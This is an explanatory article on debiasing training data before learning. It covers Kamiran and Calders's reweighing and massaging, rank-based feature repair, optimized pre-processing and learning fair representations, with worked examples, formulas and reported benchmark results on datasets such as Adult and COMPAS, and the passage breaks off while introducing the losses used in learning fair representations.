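# Debiasing Training Data Before Learning: Reweighing, Fair Representations, and How They Compare with Later Corrections

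## Group fairness and the three points where a classifier can be corrected

A classifier is a program that uses patterns in the records of earlier cases to sort new cases into classes, such as loans to grant and loans to refuse. If those records contain disparities between men and women, or between racial groups, the classifier will usually reproduce them. Researchers in group fairness measure such disparities by comparing acceptance rates or error rates across groups, and look for ways to reduce them. A developer can change the data before training, change the learning algorithm, or change how the trained model's outputs are turned into decisions. Changing the data, called pre-processing, is appealing because much of the problem originates there. Critics argue that it tends to reduce accuracy more than the alternatives do, and to improve fairness less.

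### A hiring example

The introduction to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes a company that chooses new staff based on their college grades and interview scores. These are the features, X. The group attribute, A, is a protected characteristic such as sex or race; two groups, a and b, are enough for most purposes. The label, Y, is the recorded outcome for past employees, say Y = 1 for those with good performance reviews after two years and Y = 0 for the rest. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. A learning algorithm uses these records to fit a model that gives each new applicant a score, R, the estimated probability that Y = 1. The company sets a cutoff on the score, and the resulting yes or no is the prediction, Ŷ.

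Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the smallest average error on the training records. It has no fairness term, so it does not distinguish useful patterns from stereotypes. A model that fits its data well should therefore reproduce disparities in that data by default. In the textbook's example, the model is not given the group attribute A, yet the company hires fewer people from one group because that group's past reviews were lower.

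### How data come to carry bias

Sometimes the label is itself a prejudiced decision. St. George's Hospital in London built a program that imitated its staff's assessments of medical-school applicants with 90 to 95 per cent fidelity. The staff's past decisions had been racist and sexist, so the program's were too, according to the legal journal Jotwell's review of Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). Similarly, if managers mark down group b in performance reviews, the hiring model would learn their bias. A label can also be a poor substitute for what the model is meant to predict. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but, as Chouldechova and Roth (2018) point out in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, the records show only whom the police arrested, and there is reason to think that heavier policing of minorities skews them.

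A feature can relate to the outcome differently in different groups. Chouldechova and Roth's example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. If students in the majority hire tutors, sit the exam several times and submit only their best score, while students in the minority do none of this, the same score predicts different college results in the two groups, and a single rule may be unable to fit both. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it then favours the rule that suits the larger group. A group that supplies 5 per cent of the records can add at most 5 percentage points to the average error, even if the model misclassifies all of them.

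Group b's low reviews could also be accurate, if a hostile workplace or worse schooling has lowered its members' performance. The company's records would look the same whether the disparity was real or a measurement error. Chouldechova and Roth conclude that correcting the data generally requires either knowing how the records went wrong or judging what unbiased records would look like. A pre-processing repair may therefore rest on an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

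### Why deleting the group attribute does not suffice

The simplest correction is to delete the protected attribute A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because group membership can still be predicted from other features, called proxies. For instance, the age at which someone began programming correlates with gender.

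Features that are each weak proxies for group membership can together predict it accurately. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, illustrates this with features whose averages differ only slightly between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size and the features are independent and normally distributed, each with group averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess at group membership is right 54 per cent of the time with one feature, 84 per cent with 100, and about 98 per cent with 400. With enough such features, a model trained without A can find much the same rule as it would have found with A.

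Deleting the proxies too is rarely an option, because they can also carry useful information. Long programming experience is a real qualification for a programming job, and grades are a useful predictor in the hiring example. The strength of the proxies also affects how well the more elaborate remedies work. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and group attribute and looked for properties of the data that predicted each method's results on error-rate gaps. How easily A could be guessed from the other features helped predict the results of all seven.

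### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares only people with the same label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

For y = 1, the formula equates true positive rates, here the share of suitable applicants whom the company hires. For y = 0, it equates false positive rates, the share of unsuitable applicants whom the company hires. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

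A classifier can meet demographic parity exactly and still be far from equalized odds. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and the base rate is 60 per cent in group a and 20 per cent in group b.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants (Y = 1) | 60 | 20 |
| Unsuitable applicants (Y = 0) | 40 | 80 |
| Suitable and hired | 36 | 16 |
| Unsuitable and hired | 4 | 24 |
| Positive prediction rate | 40% | 40% |
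| True positive rate | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |

Even the accuracy is equal, at 72 per cent in each group. But a suitable applicant from group a is less likely to be hired than one from group b, and 24 of the 40 people hired from group b will get poor reviews. *Classification* warns that if a company hires from two groups at equal rates, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other, the second group will end up with a bad track record.

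No useful yes-or-no classifier can satisfy both criteria when the groups' base rates differ. A group with base rate p, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR has a positive prediction rate of TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their positive prediction rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (p_a − p_b). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, in which case the prediction is unrelated to the label.

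Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In the example, a perfect predictor would hire 60 people from group a and 20 from group b, which equalized odds permits. But equalized odds treats the label as the measure of merit, so if the reviews are prejudiced, equal error rates against those reviews do little for group b. Demographic parity does not use the label, so the choice between the two criteria depends a good deal on how much one trusts Y.

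Few methods satisfy either criterion exactly, so researchers measure the remaining gap between groups. For demographic parity, this is the difference in positive prediction rates, which is zero in the table. For equalized odds, a common measure is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, both of which are 20 percentage points in the table.

### Before, during and after training

Pre-processing methods change the training data, or the form in which features reach the model, and then run an ordinary learning algorithm. They may relabel examples, reweight them (as in Kamiran and Calders's reweighing), edit features or learn a new representation. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) notes that these methods work with any model and suit people who have the data but not necessarily the model. It also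 reports the complaint that altering a dataset is intrusive. If the transformed features, Z, are statistically independent of A, then so is any prediction that a fixed rule computes from Z alone, which guarantees demographic parity whatever model is used. New labels or weights don't guarantee this, because the features are still related to A.

In-processing changes the learning algorithm or its objective, for example by adding a penalty for the gap between groups. According to *Classification*, this can give the most useful classifier because the optimisation accounts for fairness from the start. But the developer needs access to the raw data and the training pipeline, and each method typically works with only certain kinds of model.

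Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without retraining the model, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. Once the thresholds have been chosen from labelled data, each decision requires only the person's score and group, so the method works even when the model's inner workings are secret. The usual objection is that the decision-maker openly holds people to different cutoffs based on their group, and must know each person's group to do so.

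### The accuracy-fairness frontier

One can plot any trained model as a point on a chart of accuracy against disparity. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Most methods have adjustable settings, so each can produce many points. The points that no other point from the same method dominates form the method's accuracy-fairness frontier, the best accuracy it reaches at each level of disparity. One method trails another if it is less accurate at the same disparity. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compares methods in this way.

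In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict whether Americans earn more than $50,000, and measured the gap in positive predictions between White and Black people. Ordinary training gave 81.7 per cent accuracy and a gap of 17.7 points. Group thresholds gave 79.2 per cent and 0.3 points, so neither method dominates the other. Learning fair representations (LFR), a well-known pre-processing method, gave 78.7 per cent and 16.6 points, worse than group thresholds on both measures. However, the comparison includes only one point per method rather than a full frontier, and different LFR settings might change its result.

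A frontier also covers only one measure of disparity at a time. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested existing interventions on four datasets and found that they moved unfairness from one metric to another rather than reducing it on every metric. Accuracy on a frontier also means agreement with the recorded labels, even if those labels reflect prejudice.

### The usual datasets and toolkits

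Three old datasets dominate the experiments. Adult holds 48,842 records from a US Census Bureau survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict an income above $50,000. The news organisation ProPublica compiled COMPAS to audit the commercial risk-assessment tool of that name for racial bias. The dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years. German Credit describes 1,000 bank loans from 1973 to 1975 and whether the borrowers paid on time. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed fairness research from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still tests on all three, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tests on Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset.

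All three datasets have serious defects. Adult's $50,000 line fell at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Almost everyone in those groups therefore falls below the line, which makes their labels easy to predict. Ding and colleagues found that a standard model was 85 per cent accurate overall and 92.7 per cent accurate for women, whereas models are usually less accurate for disadvantaged groups. They also rebuilt the data with other income lines and found that enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A method can therefore appear to lose less accuracy on Adult than it would on other data.

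COMPAS labels record new arrests, which are a distorted measure of reoffending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also showed that ProPublica mistakenly applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. The dataset therefore kept 44.3 per cent too many reoffenders, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. In German Credit, one code covers both women who are or have been married and single men, so nobody can recover the borrower's sex from it. Fabris and colleagues list many papers that use sex as the group attribute anyway.

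Ding and colleagues built a replacement for the Adult dataset from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual survey that US law requires people to answer. The replacement has five standard tasks: predicting income, employment, public health insurance, a recent change of address and a long commute. The 2018 national datasets for these tasks contain from about 620,000 to 3.2 million records and are available through the software package folktables. They are newer, far larger and better documented than Adult, but they still cover only the United States.

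Most comparisons also use the same two free toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Microsoft's Fairlearn. AIF360 includes four pre-processing methods: reweighing, LFR, a "disparate impact remover" that edits feature values, and "optimized preprocessing", which edits features and labels together. Its ready-made datasets build in processing choices, such as dropping every row with a missing value, and researchers often don't report choices like these. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 280 experiments in 142 publications and found that researchers commonly drop small minorities or merge them into a single "other" group. For 47 of the experiments, they could not make even an educated guess at which protected attributes the researchers had used.

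## The case for correcting the data: relabelling, reweighing and resampling

The case for pre-processing is that the fault lies in the records rather than the learning algorithm, so developers should correct the records. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, illustrate this with an employment bureau that wants to partly automate matching candidates to jobs. Its records count a match as successful if the company hired the candidate, but companies had systematically favoured white men for senior board positions. The bureau wants to model only the companies' preferences that are unrelated to sex or race. Kamiran and Calders propose removing the link between group and label from the records, then training a classifier in the ordinary way. They reason that a classifier trained on the corrected data will probably show less disparity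 in its predictions.

The same reasoning applies to errors that don't involve prejudice. Suppose several researchers survey hospitals, each in a different region, and must judge whether patients are anxious. If the researcher in Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, a model trained on these diagnoses will predict more anxiety among people in Eindhoven. We can correct for this by treating region as the group attribute and removing its link with the label. This correction assumes that the researchers differ more than the patients do, and it is only as sound as that assumption.

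Pre-processing is practical because it works with any learning algorithm and uses the group attribute A only to correct the training data, so the finished classifier can decide without it. Kamiran and Calders think it contradictory to use A in decisions that are not supposed to depend on A, and they warn that a decision-maker who cancels one bias by adding an opposite one could face legal trouble. They also want the total share of positive predictions to stay about the same, since banks have limited money to lend and universities have limited places. They judge a classifier by its accuracy and its demographic parity gap.

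The simplest method Kamiran and Calders tried, suppression, deletes A and the features most strongly correlated with it. Deleting A alone did little to reduce disparity on three of their four datasets. When they trained decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, on Census Income (another name for the Adult dataset), the gap between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with sex in the data and 16.65 without it. The exception was Dutch census data from 2001, used to predict whether someone had a prestigious occupation, where deleting sex roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 to 17.92 points. Deleting correlated features as well reduced disparity further but lowered accuracy, so they used suppression mainly as a baseline for three less crude methods.

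### Massaging: swapping labels

Kamiran and Calders explain their methods with an example of ten job applicants. Four of the five men (80 per cent) and two of the five women (40 per cent) were hired, a gap of 40 percentage points. The score in the table is each applicant's chance of being hired, as estimated by a simple probabilistic model trained on the same ten records.

| | Sex | Origin | Highest degree | Job type | Hired | Score | Hired, after massaging | Weight in reweighing |
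|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | Native | High school | Board | Yes | 98% | Yes | 0.75 |
| 2 | M | Native | University | Board | Yes | 89% | Yes | 0.75 |
| 3 | M | Native | High school | Board | Yes | 98% | Yes | 0.75 |
| 4 | M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Yes | 69% | **No** | 0.75 |
| 5 | M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | No | 30% | No | 2 |
| 6 | F | Non-native | University | Education | No | 2% | No | 0.67 |
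| 7 | F | Native | High school | Education | No | 40% | **Yes** | 0.67 |
| 8 | F | Native | None | Healthcare | Yes | 76% | Yes | 1.5 |
| 9 | F | Non-native | University | Education | No | 2% | No | 0.67 |
| 10 | F | Native | High school | Board | Yes | 93% | Yes | 1.5 |

Massaging changes labels in pairs. It turns a rejected member of the disadvantaged group into a hire and a hired member of the favoured group into a rejection, so the total number of hires stays the same. With n_a and n_b people in the two groups and n in total, each swap lowers one group's rate by 1/n_a and raises the other's by 1/n_b. Together these close the gap by n/(n_a × n_b), so the number of swaps needed to close it completely is

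M = gap × n_a × n_b / n

For the ten applicants, M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The method swaps the labels of the rejected woman with the highest score (applicant 7) and the hired man with the lowest (applicant 4). Three of the five men and three of the five women then have a positive label.

Choosing borderline cases keeps the loss of accuracy small. It should also catch the wrong labels, if bias works as *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) assumes. In that paper's model, a biased assessor first judges an applicant's merit fairly, then adds a fixed bonus for a man or subtracts a fixed penalty for a woman. This changes the outcome only for people near the cutoff. The assumption would fail if, for example, a company refused even its strongest female candidates for board positions.

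Massaging also falsifies many individual records in real data. Census Income covers 16,192 women and 32,650 men, with a gap of 19.45 percentage points in the recorded labels. The formula gives about 2,100 swaps, which would change the labels of nearly 9 per cent of the people.

### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing, which Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) introduced in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, leaves every label alone and changes how much each record counts in training. A record from group a with label y gets the weight

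W(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually have them. Half of the ten applicants are women and 60 per cent of all applicants were hired, so if sex and hiring were independent, 30 per cent of applicants would be women who were hired. The actual share is 20 per cent, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

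| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men hired | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted table, women and men have the same hiring rate, 3/5. A mistake on applicant 5, the only rejected man, now counts as much in training as two unweighted mistakes. A classifier trained on this table may still make the same decisions as one trained on the original, because the features still reveal sex.

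Reweighing needs no scores and has no settings to tune, which helps explain why it is still used. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), on patients receiving medication for opioid addiction, uses it as the representative pre-processing method and describes it as giving more weight to subgroups with limited data. But a small group gains no influence overall, because the weights within any group add up to its original number of records, as in the example of five women and five men. Reweighing changes only the balance between positive and negative labels within each group.

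Some learning algorithms cannot handle weights, so Kamiran and Calders also offer two ways of resampling the data. Both aim for three hired and two rejected people of each sex, the weighted totals in the table. Uniform sampling draws the required number at random from each of the four categories and can draw the same record more than once. Preferential sampling chooses borderline records, as massaging does. Here it would duplicate the lowest-scoring hired woman (applicant 8) and the highest-scoring rejected man (5), and delete the highest-scoring rejected woman (7) and the lowest-scoring hired man (4).

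### Results on Census Income

Kamiran and Calders combined five corrections (massaging with two different scoring models, reweighing, and the two kinds of sampling) with five learning algorithms. They trained on nine-tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth, rotating until they had tested on every record. They corrected only the training data and left the test labels as they were.

One of the algorithms gives each person the majority label among the seven most similar people in the training data. Without any correction, its predictions had a gap of 17.93 points. Preferential sampling cut this to 0.11 points, even though the classifier could not use sex when making predictions. With a decision tree that could use sex, preferential sampling cut the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 per cent. Predicting a low income for everybody would be right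 about 76 per cent of the time, so this modest loss removed more than a sixth of the tree's advantage over that rule.

Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and low disparity. Reweighing and uniform sampling did less well, although reweighing kept accuracy high. Almost every combination beat suppression. Kamiran and Calders also compared their methods with two algorithms that build fairness into training, each of which, they point out, works with only one type of model. Their methods clearly beat the one based on naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and roughly matched the one based on decision trees. None of the methods reached Kamiran and Calders's theoretical ceiling, which assumes a classifier that can use A.

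A developer can combine these corrections with any learning algorithm, but the choice affects the result a good deal. The correction carried over best to unstable learners, such as decision trees, whose models change a lot when a few training records change. To test this, Kamiran and Calders applied massaging and then varied the number of neighbours a nearest-neighbour classifier consulted from 1 to 19. Consulting more neighbours makes the classifier more stable. As the number increased, both accuracy and disparity rose. They recommend an unstable learner if low disparity is the priority and a stable one if accuracy is.

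### When part of the gap has a legitimate explanation

All of these methods try to remove the entire gap. Kamiran and Calders concede that this is often too strict. They suggest that a car insurer may reasonably refuse drivers who have had several accidents, even if that means refusing more men than women. In the Adult data, women work 36.4 hours a week on average and men work 42.4. A classifier that had to assign both sexes the same average income would assign women more than men for the same hours.

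Žliobaitė and her co-authors therefore divide the gap into an explainable part and a remainder, which they call bad discrimination. In their example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to an imaginary university with two programmes.

| | Medicine: women | Medicine: men | Computer science: women | Computer science: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Admission rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
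| Corrected rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Overall, the university admits 19 per cent of women and 41 per cent of men, a gap of 22 points. Women are at a disadvantage within each programme, but they also apply more often to medicine, which is harder to enter. To separate the two effects, the method gives each programme a single admission rate, the average of its rates for men and women. At these corrected rates, the university would admit 24 per cent of women and 36 per cent of men. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points, and the other 10 are bad discrimination. In general, for an explanatory feature with values e,

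explainable gap = Σ over e of [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × corrected rate(e)

Using each programme's actual overall rate (17 per cent for medicine and 43 per cent for computer science) would move some of the bias from sex to programme. Medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, who suffered from the bias.

Žliobaitė and colleagues then apply massaging or preferential sampling separately within each value of the explanatory feature, until men and women both have the corrected rate. They tested these "local" methods with decision trees, using each feature in turn as the explanatory one. On Adult, the original "global" methods overcorrected, putting men at a disadvantage after allowing for working hours, age or marital status. The local methods brought bad discrimination close to zero in every case except massaging with family relationship as the explanatory feature.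 They worked less well on the Dutch census, where few features are closely related to sex. Accuracy fell by at most 5 per cent.

The calculation cannot determine which explanations are legitimate, so Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that to the law or to experts. As a warning, they cite the relationship feature in the Adult dataset, which accounts for much of the income gap but largely encodes sex, since two of its values are "husband" and "wife". They also assume that the explanatory feature is itself free of discrimination. If schools had steered girls away from computer science, the method would still count the resulting 12 points as explained.

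### Who bears the cost of reweighing

Sometimes the groups' base rates differ and the labels are correct, as can happen with a disease. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated this situation to see who loses when a developer applies Kamiran and Calders's weights. One group had a base rate of 10 per cent and the other 7, 10 or 13.5 per cent, and the second group made up either a fifth or half of the data. They generated data for 10,000 people for each combination, repeated this 3,000 times, and trained six types of classifier with and without the weights.

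With logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, reweighing roughly halved the gap between the groups in positive predictions. When the smaller group had the higher base rate, the gap fell from 4.1 to 2.1 points. But the model also missed more of that group's true cases, 36.8 per cent instead of 30.7, or about 82 more per 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, and about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the increase in the smaller group's missed cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points with every classifier, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gaps would not have noticed this increase.

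The reason lies in how the weights move the predictions. The log-odds of an event with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). In a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighing shifts the log-odds of everyone in group g by

log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of group g's base rate

Every group thus moves towards the overall base rate. That rate is closer to the larger group's own rate, so the larger group moves less than the smaller one. In the simulations, the group with the higher base rate moved by −0.26 when it was the minority and by −0.07 when it was the majority.

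The same shift helps a minority with the lower base rate, whose missed cases fell by 11.2 points. Raising a group's predicted risk can also be right if its recorded base rate is too low. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may miss in minority women because they screen them less often. However, the study's models could use group membership, and the other features contained no information about it. The harms may be distributed differently when a developer withholds A but proxies for it remain, the setting Kamiran and Calders had in mind.

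### Newer ways of choosing the weights

The original weights require counting how often each combination of group and label occurs. This fails when either is continuous, such as a crime rate or the percentage of residents who are Black, because each combination may occur only once. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) replaces the counts with estimates of density, which is how crowded the data are around a point. One version counts the records within a fixed distance of the point. The other centres a bell curve on every record and adds up the curves' heights at the point. The formula for W stays the same, and with yes-or-no labels and two groups, the results are identical to ordinary reweighing.

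Xi and Yu aim for separation, which requires predictions to be independent of A among people with the same Y. For yes-or-no predictions, this is equalized odds. They prove that their weights achieve it on the training data if the features X are independent of A given Y. Under that condition, the weights remove every link between A and the other variables, so the model learns to predict from X alone, and X contains no information about A beyond what is already in Y. The condition is demanding, and it fails in Chouldechova and Roth's SAT example, where scores differ by group even among students who do equally well at college.

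The method still did well on real data. Xi and Yu measured separation with a ratio that equals 1 when the criterion holds perfectly. In predicting the first-year grades of 22,407 law students, the version that counts nearby records reduced the ratio between Black and white students from 1.240 to 1.032, while the average squared error rose only from 0.073 to 0.074. In predicting crime rates in 1,994 US communities, it reduced the ratio from 1.579 to 1.099, but the share of variation the model explained fell from 63 to 56 per cent.

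Xi and Yu report that their method reduces three measures of unfairness by an average of 71 per cent compared with all other treatments. The reduction is usually smaller when the comparison is with other fairness methods. Against the best of these on each measure, it ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters on real data. Xi and Yu acknowledge that none of those methods was designed for separation.

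Other methods let records with the same group and label have different weights. They rely on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one record counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model. *FairIF* (2022) uses them to find weights that equalise a chosen performance measure between two groups. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary model, then estimates how removing each record would change the model's total error on each group. If removing a record would help the disadvantaged group more than the favoured one, *IFFair* reduces its weight, within limits meant to protect accuracy. It then trains the model again. One variant gives all the records it selects the same new weight, and the other sets a weight for each.

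Yang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. With logistic regression and individual weights, the demographic parity gap shrank by 53.8 per cent on average, the gap in false positive rates by 81.8 per cent and the equalized odds gap by 61.2 per cent. By their count, the method beat other pre-processing methods on fairness in 254 of 304 comparisons, and in 85 of 106 with a small neural network.

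The gains were uneven, though. On Adult, the neural network's demographic parity gap fell only from 19.3 to 17.3 points. On COMPAS it fell from 16.0 to 8.4 points. A much simpler method, which weights each record by the inverse frequency of its combination of group and label, reduced the COMPAS gap to 3.7 points but was less accurate, at 59.2 per cent against IFFair's 61.7. IFFair's weights also depend on a particular trained model, which removes some of the model independence that made pre-processing attractive. For neural networks, Yang and colleagues had to approximate each record's influence from the last layer alone.

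## The case for transforming the data: repaired features and fair representations

Relabelling and reweighing leave the proxies in the data, while other pre-processing methods change the features themselves. Many of these methods aim for a fair representation, Z, that keeps the useful information in X but drops the information about the group.

The proof that an independent Z guarantees demographic parity takes two lines. Let g(z) be the probability that a classifier accepts someone whose representation is z. For group a,

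P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ over z of g(z) × P(Z = z | A = a)

= Σ over z of g(z) × P(Z = z)

The second line follows from independence and does not depend on the group, so group b's acceptance rate must be the same. This holds for any type of classifier that uses only Z. A lender who adds applicants' postcodes to Z loses the guarantee.

When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, because a group's error rate is at least the difference between its acceptance rate and its base rate. If the base rates are 60 and 20 per cent and both groups have the same acceptance rate, their error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. With groups of equal size, at least a fifth of all predictions will therefore disagree with the recorded labels, however informative the features are.

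### One party prepares the data, others use them

The guarantee lets one organisation take responsibility for fairness while others concentrate on prediction. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagine an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, that converts people's records into Z. Vendors receive only Z and build whatever classifiers they want. The idea comes from earlier work by Dwork and colleagues, who assumed someone could supply a fair measure of how similar any two people are. Zemel and colleagues wanted to learn much of that measure from data.

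Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, give the example of online advertising, where a data owner sells records to a vendor that predicts who will want a product. The vendor may be indifferent, wanting accurate predictions whether or not they are fair, or adversarial, wanting to discriminate. A representation Z that is independent of the sensitive attribute would protect against both. Reweighing wouldn't stop either kind of vendor, because one that receives the original features can ignore the weights.

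### Matching the groups rank by rank

The most direct way to make a feature independent of the group is to give it the same distribution in every group. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) do this by rank in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They start from American discrimination law, under which a neutral-looking hiring rule can be unlawful if its results differ widely between groups. A common rule of thumb is that the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. They reason that if nobody can predict the group from the features, no classifier that uses only those features will fall below this threshold.

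The repair method takes a person's rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in each group, and replaces the person's score with the median of those scores. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. In the paper's invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50.

| Position within own group | Man's score | Woman's score | Repaired score for both |
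|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 400 | 550 | 475 |
| One standard deviation above | 450 | 650 | 550 |
| Two standard deviations above | 500 | 750 | 625 |

The best-scoring man still ranks first among men, but a score of 625 no longer indicates a person's sex. The median also requires the smallest total shift in the two groups' scores of any distribution they could share.

A developer who finds the drawbacks of full repair too great can move each score only part of the way, using a setting λ that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). At λ = 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. Software toolkits offer this method as the "disparate impact remover". *fairmodels* (2021), which describes one such toolkit, gives the example of age, where the repair changes people's ages in the data but preserves the order of seniority within each group.

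The method handles only features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their data. They also repair each feature separately, and their proof of independence applies to a single feature. Suppose maths and verbal scores rise together in one group but move in opposite directions in the other. After the repair, a classifier could still use the two scores together to predict the group, even though it couldn't do so from either score alone.

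Repairing the data reduced utility much more on some datasets than on others. Feldman and colleagues measured utility as 1 minus the average of the error rates for people with positive labels and people with negative labels. With sex as the group attribute in Adult, full repair reduced utility only from about 74 to 72 per cent. With age as the group attribute in German Credit, utility fell from about 72 to 50 per cent, no better than random guessing. They suspect that the data, rather than their method, explains the difference, since other fairness methods also lost accuracy on German Credit.

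Feldman and colleagues report better accuracy than rival methods at any given level of fairness, but part of this advantage did not come from the repair. Even on unrepaired data, their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the one Zemel and colleagues had used as a baseline. Feldman's team thinks this may be because it gave positive and negative labels equal weight in training.

### Limiting the change to each record

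Rank repair can change a person's record drastically. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, set an explicit limit on such changes. Their method looks for a randomised rule that turns each person's features and label, (X, Y), into new ones, (X′, Y′). It solves this problem:

minimise the distance between the distributions of (X′, Y′) and (X, Y)

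subject to |P(Y′ = y | A = a) / target(y) − 1| ≤ ε for every group a and label y

and E[δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | A = a, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c for every a, x and y

The objective keeps the dataset as a whole close to the original. The limit ε keeps each group's share of positive labels close to a common target, such as the overall rate. The function δ assigns a penalty to each change to a record, and c caps the expected penalty for every type of person. A developer can forbid some changes, such as turning a very low credit score into a very high one, by giving them extremely large penalties.

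The cap on individual changes is essential because without it, the rule could replace every record with a random draw from the whole population. The dataset would look the same overall and every group would have the same rate of positive labels, but each person's new record would be unrelated to the original one.

Calmon and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 COMPAS records, using age, number of previous crimes and severity of the charge as features. They required the reoffending rates of any two groups to be within about 10 per cent of each other, and set a penalty high enough to effectively rule out relabelling a non-reoffender as a reoffender.

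| Recorded reoffending rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

For young Black men who had reoffended, the most common edit was to change the label to "did not reoffend", and the second most common was to move them from the under-25 age group to the 25–45 group. The recorded reoffending rate for Black men fell by almost a third. If heavier policing explains the original difference in rates, these edits may bring the records closer to the truth. Otherwise they make accurate records false. Calmon and colleagues present the example as a technical demonstration and take no position on which is the case.

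The two limits can also conflict. With a tighter cap on individual changes (c = 0.25 instead of 0.5), the method found no solution once ε fell to around 0.2.

This method doesn't make the features independent of A, so the two-line proof doesn't apply. Its limit applies to the new labels, and a model that learns those labels accurately and can use A will stay within roughly the same limit. If the model can't use A, the limit carries over only when X′ accounts for the whole relationship between A and Y′. Adding that requirement makes the optimisation much harder, because a standard solver is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution. The method also has to estimate how often each combination of values occurs, which is practical only with a few coarse features. Calmon and colleagues trained no classifiers in this paper, so their results cover the edited data but not the decisions of models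 trained on it.

### Learning fair representations from prototypes

Zemel and colleagues learn Z instead of editing the original features. Their method, LFR, describes each person by their resemblance to a small number of prototypes, which are like imaginary people whose features the algorithm chooses. A person with features x belongs to prototype k to the degree

M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ over j of exp(−d(x, v_j))

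Here v_k holds the prototype's features and d measures distance. A person's memberships add up to 1, and closer prototypes get larger shares. Each prototype also has a score between 0 and 1, and the prediction is the average of these scores, weighted by membership. Someone who belongs 70, 20 and 10 per cent to prototypes with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gets a prediction of 0.74.

The algorithm chooses the prototypes, their scores and the distance measure together, by minimising a weighted sum of three losses.

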